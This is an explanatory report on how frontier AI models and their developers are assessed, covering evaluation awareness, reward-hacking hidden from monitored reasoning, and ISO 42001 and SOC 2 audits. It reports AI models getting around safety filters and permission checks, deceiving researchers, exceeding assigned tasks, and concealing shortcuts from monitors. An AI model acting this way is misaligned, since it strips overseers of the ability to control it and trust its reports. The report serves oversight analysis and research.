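A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently with customers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card that suggest such recognition is common. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's behavioral audit, and a judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more requires a link between that recognition and a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

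These figures show that recognition influenced the model's choices, but not whether it made them better or worse. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, and finds even the 43 percent figure hard to interpret because the wording is confusing and the disclosure is incomplete.

An audit could misstate how often a model misbehaves with customers if the model acts differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose Larkfield audits its model in 1,000 conversations and finds misconduct in 10, a rate of 1 percent. Suppose also that the model recognized a test in 430 of them and behaved well in all 430. The 10 failures then all come from the other 570, a rate of about 1.75 percent. The rate among customers could be higher still if the scenarios most likely to elicit misconduct are also the easiest to recognize as tests, because the model might have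 misbehaved in some of the 430 if it hadn't recognized them. But a model might also behave worse in a scenario it takes for a game than it would in real use, in which case the audit would overstate the danger.

Larkfield could narrow the range by running each scenario with and without the telltale signs and comparing the results. That requires knowing which signs the model detects. Examining the model's internal activity may help, but an outside tester who can only send it messages doesn't have that access.

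### Why a low score is hard to interpret

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability, because it is holding back, or because the testers set it up poorly. Testing the helpful-only version avoids most refusals, though Anthropic found that it still refused, or underperformed on, a small share of the biology tasks.

Setting the model up well is harder. In the RNA exercise, the model normally had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for each attempt. Anthropic then repeated the exercise with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic made these changes together, so nobody can tell which helped most, but the model could clearly do better than its ordinary score. A patient attacker with notes from earlier failures would work in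 conditions more like the second set.

Even the software that runs a test can change a ranking. Anthropic updated its version of the virology questions to support newer models' thinking and effort settings. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard gaps of this size as meaningful, which seems right. But the two planning exercises have a cutoff of 0.80, and one of the model's scores was 0.81. If a technical update can move that score by a similar amount, whether it lands above or below the cutoff depends partly on luck.

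The result of an assessment also depends on how skilled the assessors are at questioning the model. Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and they found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic concludes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. This is somewhat reassuring about amateurs, but it also means that an assessor who finds no danger after a week may not have phrased the questions well enough.

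### Questions the model may have seen

A model's training text may include a test's questions and answers, so a high score can reflect memory rather than ability. This problem, called contamination, mostly makes models look more capable than they are, so it matters more to a bank choosing a loan assistant than to an assessor looking for dangerous abilities. But it can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model has seen the approved answers to a safety test and repeats them.

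Evaluators usually keep test questions private so that a model can't answer from memory. For the test with virus shells, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 altered sequences that it had never published, and Mythos 5.1 had to estimate the chance that each would assemble into a working shell. It had no internet access and no examples with answers, and in the main version of the test it couldn't use an existing protein model. It could submit its predictions only once per attempt, so it couldn't adjust them in response to the grades. Over eight attempts, it did better on average than a simple use of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on proteins. Since it couldn't have memorized the answers, it must have been applying general knowledge of biology to new cases.

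Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes and have to trust whoever wrote them. There are also no human scores for this test to show how hard it is. When a test is public, models may find the answers online. Anthropic uses *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known set of difficult questions, to test how well models search the web, and it publishes a blocklist for the exam, presumably to keep them from finding the answers there.

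### The tested version and the one in use

Developers test several snapshots of a model during training, and the most demanding tests take too long to repeat on the final one. Participants in the expert sessions generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic suspects showed some of the model's scientific weaknesses more strongly than the final version. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 because of those weaknesses, so the decision rests partly on a version that may have been worse at science than the one customers got. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and stands by its conclusion, but says the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence.

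The instructions surrounding a model also change its behavior. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, improved its answers when Anthropic tested it there. A customer like Eastmoor writes its own instructions, so a result from claude.ai may not hold for the bank's assistant, even before any configuration drift.

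Some behavior is too rare for tests to find reliably. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In a few cases, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Even at a rate of 0.01 percent, an assessor who ran 1,000 realistic scenarios would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no cases, while a company whose model gives a million responses a day would have about 100 daily. Anthropic found these cases by monitoring its own deployment, and an organizational assessment can check whether a company does this.

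### Why training history matters

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a model's reasoning became a worse guide to its conduct. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut, such as altering the check on its program instead of fixing the program. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assessor can often catch a shortcut by reading it. In the Google run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

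*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer report on the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

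Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start, 11 of them silently. If the features in its solutions track the real number of shortcuts, it took about 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently. An assessor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, although the model was cheating more often and hiding it about four times as often.

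An assessor who reads only a model's reasoning may be unable to tell whether it has learned not to cheat or only not to mention cheating. The assessor also needs to know what the training rewarded and penalized, and whether the reasoning itself was graded. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize a model's reasoning. But a written policy against doing so is not enough, because a company can do it by accident, as Google did. The assessor would have to inspect the training records or talk to the engineers, which is usually part of an organizational assessment.

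Researchers are trying to make this kind of inference more exact. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works on frontier models, an assessor with training data could investigate why a bad tendency appeared and whether a fix removed its cause or only the symptom.

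For now, what an assessment can establish depends largely on whether somebody has thought of the right test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist. The ability matters because a model that has it could keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested in this respect, and took that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

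### When a company acts on the result

Despite these difficulties, tests of models do catch serious problems. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which observers expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

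No review of company procedures would have uncovered this, since the fault was in the model's behavior. But the tests protected customers only because OpenAI acted on the results, despite having good commercial reasons to go ahead with a launch only a few weeks away. OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision. If it had lowered that standard, it might have launched anyway and reported the same findings in a paragraph of a system card.

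Anthropic's card reports several unwelcome findings about a model that the company did release. For example, an outside tester found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. The faults in OpenAI's model may well have been worse, but each company judged its own case by its own standard. An outside assessor can check whether a developer set its standard before seeing the results, and who had the power to overrule it.

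Shelving a release also doesn't settle whether the company will use the model internally. A model that works well without supervision is useful to its developer's engineers, but it puts them at risk if it exceeds its instructions. If Larkfield canceled a launch but kept the model for internal use, its customers would be safe from that model, but Larkfield would still need to control it as a deployer.

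### What outsiders could examine in 2026

At the start of the year, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outsiders could question a chatbot, but usually could not find out the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer had softened or withheld a bad result. When developers gave deeper access, they usually negotiated a separate contract for each assessment, and the public rarely saw the terms. Developers also had considerable influence over when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors could publish.

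A developer that controls an assessment's timing can give testers too few days to set the model up well, and one that controls its scope can leave out the internal version. If the developer also controls publication, readers will see the favorable reports but not know how many others there were.

Some outside evaluators were able to check considerably more. Anthropic gave testers a version of its model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both, and considered their findings in deciding to launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research and got results consistent with Anthropic's. Dyno graded the predictions about virus shells itself. Even so, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Its case that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research relied partly on internal measures of research speed, many of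 which it removed from the public version of its risk report because it considered them sensitive.

Access varied by company. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a diverse set of outside testers, while Anthropic had the highest overall grade. By December, Apollo Research had announced a pilot with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations", a name that suggests evaluators working more closely with the company than an ordinary contract allows.

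Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see far more, including the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. At their lowest assurance level, which corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means for such an audit. Sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

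## What do ISO 42001 and SOC 2 examine, and what do they leave out?

The deep audits that Brundage and colleagues want are still rare, but two shallower assessments of organizations are routine, and OpenAI and Anthropic advertise both. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, and companies that meet it can be certified. It can cover a company as a developer, a deployer or both. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a company looks after the services it runs and the data it holds for customers. It mostly concerns the operator of a hosted service, so Larkfield's report would cover the filtered service it sells.

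### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) is an identical edition. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's standards for quality and information security.

| Clause | What the company must do | What this could mean at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
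| 4. Context | Determine its roles with respect to its AI systems, and set the boundaries of the management system | Larkfield records that it both trains and uses models, and decides whether its research division falls inside the boundary |
| 5. Leadership | Have top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The chief executive signs a policy and puts a named person in charge of release reviews |
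| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess risks and impacts, and choose controls | Larkfield lists help with malware as a risk and chooses filters to reduce it |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and well-kept documents | Larkfield keeps proof that its testers have the right training |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at set intervals and before significant changes | Larkfield reassesses its coding agent before connecting it to more servers |
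| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top managers review the system | Internal auditors discover that two releases went out without a sign-off |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, find their causes and look for similar ones elsewhere | Larkfield changes its release software so that nobody can skip the sign-off |

Clause 6 of ISO 42001 matters most for safety. The company first decides what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, estimates how likely each one is and how it would affect the company, individuals and society, and ranks them. It chooses controls and compares them with a reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. Finally, the responsible managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

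Annex A of ISO 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to an article by a manager at the American audit firm Schellman (Sigman 2025, *ISO 42001*). Some controls require documents, such as a policy or a record of where training data came from. Others require practices, such as keeping event logs at least while a system is in use, giving outsiders a way to report harm, and letting staff raise concerns. The accompanying guidance calls for protecting staff who raise concerns from reprisals.

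A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the ones it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. Eastmoor Bank trains no models, so it could reasonably leave out some controls on model design. It would probably keep the one on suppliers, which requires a process for making sure that any model the bank buys fits its approach to responsible AI. An auditor can challenge a weak justification, but customers often can't, because they never see the statement. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that neither OpenAI's statement nor Anthropic's is public.

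The standard also requires an impact assessment, which must consider the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies in the setting where the system will run. At Eastmoor, this would mean asking what happens to applicants whom the assistant wrongly marks down. At Larkfield, foreseeable misuse includes hacking. The company uses the results in its risk assessment and decides which outsiders, if any, see them. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) explains that a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, offers guidance on impact assessments.

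### The company sets its own passing score

ISO/IEC 42001 does not state how safe a model must be. One control in Annex A requires the company to define how it will test an AI system and specify its testing criteria. The guidance suggests that these criteria might include acceptable error rates, but the company sets the rates.

Suppose Larkfield allows its filtered service to give useful help with malware in at most 1 of every 1,000 test attempts, while a competitor allows 50. If each company documents its limit, tests against it and deals with the results, both can hold the same certificate.

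Now suppose Larkfield's tests find useful help in 4 attempts out of 1,000. Under the guidance, Larkfield should reconsider or manage the shortfall. It could improve the filters or restrict who can buy the service. It could also, it seems, raise its limit to 5, as long as the managers with the authority to accept the extra risk do so on the record. But if Larkfield ignored its limit and launched anyway, an auditor who found the launch could report a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), because another control requires a company to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment.

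The standard sets no threshold because it applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, and no single error rate would suit a loan assistant, a translation tool and a model that can plan experiments with viruses. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, companies must monitor their management systems but can decide what to measure. A standard written only for frontier developers could set common limits on dangerous capabilities, but assessors would still face the problem Anthropic had with Mythos 5.1, where test scores alone did not show whether the model was above or below a threshold.

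ISO 42001 goes beyond paperwork by requiring the company to monitor whether its controls work and to verify that its treatment of each risk is effective. But it defines effectiveness as the extent to which the company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with modest plans can count as fully effective.

### What the auditors do

ISO's general rulebook prescribes two stages for the certification audit. In the first, auditors review documents, including the scope, policies, risk assessment methods and statement of applicability. In the second, they examine all the Annex A controls the company has included and interview the people responsible for them. Tamura, who also works at Schellman, says that for AI management systems the first stage typically takes one or two days, and the second usually follows four to twelve weeks later and takes from three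 days to nine or more. Sigman puts the second stage at one to three weeks. The yearly surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial audit and often check only a sample of controls.

*ISO 42001 Evidence*, which an assessor wrote for the access-control software company Teleport, describes what counts as proof. Its example is Annex A control A.4.5, which requires a company to document the computing resources its AI systems use. Under this control, the assessor asks about access reviews, in which somebody checks who can reach those resources and whether they still need access. The assessor has seen companies fail because they could not show that they followed their procedures consistently, rather than only in the week before the audit. Some had kept no proof of their reviews, some had proof that wasn't linked to a person or a date, and some had never had the control. The assessor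 can't tell these cases apart from the outside and gives credit for none of them.

A promise from Larkfield to review access every quarter would be weak evidence. Four dated records, each with the reviewer's name and a list of the accounts they closed, would be much better. Those records would show that people at Larkfield regularly check who has access, but they might not show what the internal coding agent could do with its own access unless the reviewers included software agents in the list.

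### Who checks the certifiers

When demand for certificates began, buyers had trouble telling good ones from bad. Sigman recalls that one organization claimed to be the first to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification before the final draft of the standard was released. Every year, an accredited certifier has to let the accreditation body watch one of its audits and review its methods and the competence of its staff.

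ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifying AI management systems is a new market, so the people working in it need specific competence criteria. The final draft ISO (2025) circulated for a vote has sections on auditors' technical knowledge, the use of outside experts, the content of certificates and surveillance. An annex sets rules for how long audits should take, which is useful because a certifier that competes on price has a reason to send fewer people for fewer days. None of the draft's headings concerns testing a model.

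The standard also limits conflicts of interest. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, quotes the rule that a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Without this rule, an audit firm could design Larkfield's risk process for a fee and then certify its own work.

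National accreditation for ISO 42001 has taken time. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reports that Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for the standard, BSI, in January 2026. Anthropic had obtained its certificate a year earlier, from a certifier with American accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months after Anthropic's certification, so Anthropic's first auditors worked without the AI-specific rules.

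### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2, in five categories:

- **Security:** protection against unauthorized access.
- **Availability:** whether the service is up and running when customers need it.
- **Processing integrity:** whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.
- **Confidentiality:** protection of information that the company has agreed to keep secret.
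- **Privacy:** the handling of personal information.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the other categories to add. Its managers provide a description of the system along with their assertion, and the accountant's opinion covers both. A Type II report, which covers a period of time, also lists the accountant's tests and their results.

Those results can include exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. For example, the accountant might check 25 employees who left Larkfield during the year and find that two could still log in a week later. The accountant reports the exception and judges whether it is serious enough to affect the opinion. A report can therefore open with a favorable opinion and list exceptions near the end, where a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

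A report may also leave out controls that the customer's safety depends on. If Larkfield rents its servers from a cloud company, its managers can exclude the cloud company's controls from the description, and Eastmoor would need a second report to learn about them. Other controls are the customer's job. Larkfield's managers might assume in the description that each customer closes the accounts of departing staff and keeps its passwords secret. If Eastmoor doesn't close a former loan officer's account, that person could still read applicants' files, even if Larkfield's SOC 2 report has no exceptions.

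SOC 2 has no specific requirements for AI, as Sigman points out, although a company can ask the accountant to examine AI controls that fit one of the categories. Suppose Eastmoor's assistant gives lower ratings to applicants with foreign surnames. The usual categories would not reveal the problem, because the servers could still be secure, the service reliable and the files confidential. Processing integrity comes closest, but it was designed for systems such as payroll software, where everybody can agree on the right answer.

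### Which frontier companies hold what

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from Schellman. Bodkin and colleagues looked them up in a public certificate database in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The "development and deployment" of its models and products | The Claude models, their deployments, and research and development that supports them |
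| Date of the statement of applicability | November 8, 2025 | July 31, 2025 |
| SOC 2 | Type II, for business products and the service through which developers use its models | Types I and II, for commercial products |

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate on January 13, 2025, describing it as independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic tests its models and follows up on the results, but the standard doesn't specify how rigorous the tests must be.

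Other large companies, including Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, have certificates for parts of their business, according to CEPA. Microsoft's covers, among other things, a catalog of models that it hosts for customers, including OpenAI's, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. The same OpenAI model can therefore be sold under two certificates, one for how OpenAI manages its work as developer and provider, and one for how Microsoft manages a service built on another company's model. IBM's certificate covers the management system behind its Granite models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Anyone can download those models, so many of the places where they run are outside that system's control.

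### Did OpenAI's audits cover its research in July 2026?

This matters because some of the most serious recent incidents did not involve products. Bodkin and colleagues mention that OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, involved a model that OpenAI had not released. If auditors had examined only ChatGPT and other products, their reports would provide no evidence about the place where that incident began.

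The wording of OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate suggests that research was at least partly in scope. The certificate covers the development of models and lists OpenAI as an AI producer, AI developer and AI provider. Schellman quotes ISO's definition of an AI producer as an organization that "designs, develops, tests, and deploys" products or services that use AI. It would be strange if "development" excluded the people who train and test the models.

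But the public wording does not mention research environments or internal testing. The three roles don't include AI user, which the standard lists separately and which fits OpenAI's staff when they work with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* web page mentions only two of the roles, producer and provider, and describes the system as covering the company's consumer and business products and models. The statement of applicability might settle which controls apply to internal testing, but it isn't public. Even if internal testing was in scope, the auditors may not have sampled it.

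The security audits were narrower. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, lists eight business products and the audits that cover each one. The list includes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the platform that gives developers access to OpenAI's models, but no research or internal testing environment. The company's certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, covers a similar set of services. Products and research may share some staff, networks and login systems, so some of the controls the auditors tested probably protected both. Still, nothing in the public scope suggests that an auditor gave an opinion on whether OpenAI could contain a model during an internal test.

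OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the latest SOC 2 report as covering July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, so it does not cover anything that happened in July 2026. The report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity.

Anthropic's certificate is clearer about research, since its scope includes "AI Research & Development activities supporting the above services". That probably covers the training of a model for sale. It is less clear whether it covers an experimental model that Anthropic never intends to sell. For SOC 2, *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a form from the Texas government program TX-RAMP, describes Claude for Enterprise as running in a production environment that auditors have assessed. A production environment serves customers, so this also provides no evidence about research systems.

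### Five releases between two audits

A three-year certificate made sense for factories that changed their equipment every few years. In 2026 alone, Anthropic released at least Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (jointly), Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (jointly). At this rate, a company would make about fifteen releases during one certificate's term, and its certifier would visit three times, once for the initial certification and twice for surveillance.

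In July 2026, the statement of applicability for Anthropic's certificate was a year old. OpenAI's was dated ten months before GPT-6 Astra launched. Neither breaches the standard, since a company's release rules can stay the same while its models change. A good auditor would pick one or two recent releases and check that the company had followed its rules. The company must also repeat its own risk assessment whenever it proposes a significant change, without waiting for the certifier.

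The weakness is that the company decides what counts as significant. If Larkfield treats a new model as a minor update, it may skip the assessment, and the certifier might learn of this up to a year later, if that release is in the sample. Eastmoor should therefore ask for the assessment of the specific model it uses.

### When the evidence itself is in doubt

In March 2026, a scandal raised the possibility that some of the evidence behind SOC 2 reports was fake. Delve, a startup worth about $300 million, sold software that promised to get companies through SOC 2 and other audits quickly. *Delve*, an anonymous online exposé by DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of producing false evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that signed whatever they received. It also alleged that the "US-based auditors" Delve advertised were Indian firms. According to The American Bazaar, the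 exposé accuses Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

Delve disputes this, saying the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed, though neither proves the allegations. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver writes that he had not verified the claims but found them specific enough to take seriously.

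Templates could plausibly explain identical descriptions, because many small software companies use the same cloud services and policies. They would be a much less plausible explanation for identical test results, since two companies will rarely have the same number of departing employees or make the same mistakes. A buyer could roughly check any SOC 2 report by looking for details that could only be true of the company it describes.

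The clients that Inc. names are startups, and the allegations are not evidence that the reports on OpenAI or Anthropic are unreliable. But they point to a weakness in the arrangement, since a company selling quick results can both prepare a client's evidence and steer the client to an auditor. The ban on consulting in ISO/IEC 42006 would stop a certifier from preparing evidence for its own ISO/IEC 42001 clients. It would do less to stop a separate consultant from sending every client to a certifier known for asking few questions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the liability. If Eastmoor had chosen a supplier because of such a report, it might have to explain to its own regulator why it did not check further.

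### Approval without understanding

Even genuine records don't prove that a control works. Larkfield might require an engineer to approve every change to its training software, and its logs might show that engineers did. But if AI agents wrote most of the changes, the engineers may have approved code they didn't understand.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that this is already a risk at frontier companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. The definition does not require that person to understand the result. ISO/IEC 42001 requires staff to be competent through education, training or experience. A company can show this with résumés and course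 certificates, and the standard does not require anyone to check whether staff understand a particular piece of work.

The paper's remedy is a "comprehension audit", in which an independent auditor would choose an experiment or a change to the training process and question the people responsible. They would have to answer without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. If they could not explain the work, that part of it would stop until they could. Nobody has tried this at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten pieces of work would fail. The idea is promising because it tests whether human oversight works, which an approval log does not show. But it would also slow research, and a team that fully understood its work could still build something dangerous.

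### What the records are good for

Supporters of these standards value certification because the company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, and an outsider checks whether it does. They don't usually claim that a certificate proves a model safe, and CEPA says that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent misuse of Claude. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave the company a structure for managing AI risks while rigid laws were lagging behind the technology. Synthesia has an interest in defending a credential that helps it win customers, but a small company with no risk process would probably benefit from having to create one.

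There is a stronger case for the records than for the certificate. Larkfield's coding agent copied passwords in its second month of internal use. If the company had included the agent in its management system and applied the relevant controls, it would have event logs from that month, a named person responsible for the agent and a channel for engineers to report concerns. Clause 10 of ISO 42001 would then require Larkfield to look for the cause and check whether other agents had the same fault. These measures might not have stopped the agent, but they could have helped someone notice sooner.

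Such records also improve model assessments, since an assessor may need them to trace an error like the misplaced penalty in Google's training run. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for developers to document the design and development of their systems, though it leaves much of the detail to them. Without these documents, an assessor who arrives months later has to rely on what the engineers remember.

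## What do medical device rules show about checking the product, the maker and the hospital?

Medical device law has required checks on both the product and its maker for decades. Before a company can sell a device that might seriously hurt someone, an outside examiner usually reviews the device, and an inspector or auditor checks how the company designs and makes its products. The manufacturer corresponds to the AI developer and the hospital to the deployer, and device law requires much less of the hospital. American regulators have also tried reviewing products more lightly when they trust the manufacturer, which provides some evidence about the limits of that approach.

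### Two checks before a sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, most AI devices fall in the middle class and reach the market through a route called 510(k). For this route, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which creates a category for it. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer.

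The FDA reviews a specific device for a specific purpose, but the review is not always demanding. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list by August 2024, of which 877 were cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Manufacturers reported no clinical performance study in almost a quarter of the submissions, and in nearly a fifth it was unclear whether there had been one.

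The FDA checks the manufacturer separately. Since February 2, 2026, its quality rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management systems at device companies. The standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but American device makers are legally required to meet it. Under the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a private certificate of conformity to ISO 13485 does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. Inspectors can also now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule let companies withhold. Staff might write less candid audits if they expect an inspector to read them, but the FDA responds that manufacturers already have to show these records to other regulators.

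In the European Union, a notified body usually checks both the product and the manufacturer, which chooses and pays it. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, makers of the simplest devices can mostly declare conformity themselves. For riskier devices, the notified body typically audits the maker's quality management system and reads the technical documentation, a file that covers the device's intended purpose, design, risks and test results. It assesses this file for every device in the highest class but only for a sample in the middle classes, which include most diagnostic software. A company with ten similar middle-class products might therefore sell all of them after the notified body has read the file on one and relied on the company audit for the other nine.

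### Approving an update before it exists

Regulators reviewing a medical device have traditionally assumed that it will stay much the same after it goes on sale. An American manufacturer that makes a significant change normally has to go back to the FDA. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress authorized the predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the plan as a playbook for future updates, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

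Suppose a company called Norwell sells software that marks possible tumors on chest X-rays. Under its plan, Norwell will retrain the software each year on images from newer scanners, then test it on 2,000 X-rays that were not used in training. It will release the new version only if that version finds at least 90 percent of confirmed tumors and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the new version meets both conditions, Norwell can release it without asking the FDA. But if Norwell wants the software to look for tuberculosis too, it needs a new submission, because the plan does not list that change.

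The FDA approves the test and the passing score in advance, but Norwell runs the test. The new version may reach patients before any inspector sees the 92 percent figure, so the arrangement depends on Norwell's records and the quality system that produces them. It is still stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company decides for itself whether an update is significant. A frontier developer could handle configuration drift similarly, with a list of permitted changes to its filters and a test that each change must pass.

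Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had one. Dabek and colleagues, who conducted the study, found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with differing levels of experience and could not identify what was holding the others back. Perhaps many companies do not know a year ahead what they will want to change. A frontier developer would probably find its changes even harder to predict.

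### Nine companies and a lighter review

In 2017, the FDA began a pilot of Software Precertification, a proposed system that would assess a company before its products. The nine participants were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA would appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". A company that did well would get a streamlined review of its products, or perhaps no review for low-risk ones, and would monitor how its products performed in use.

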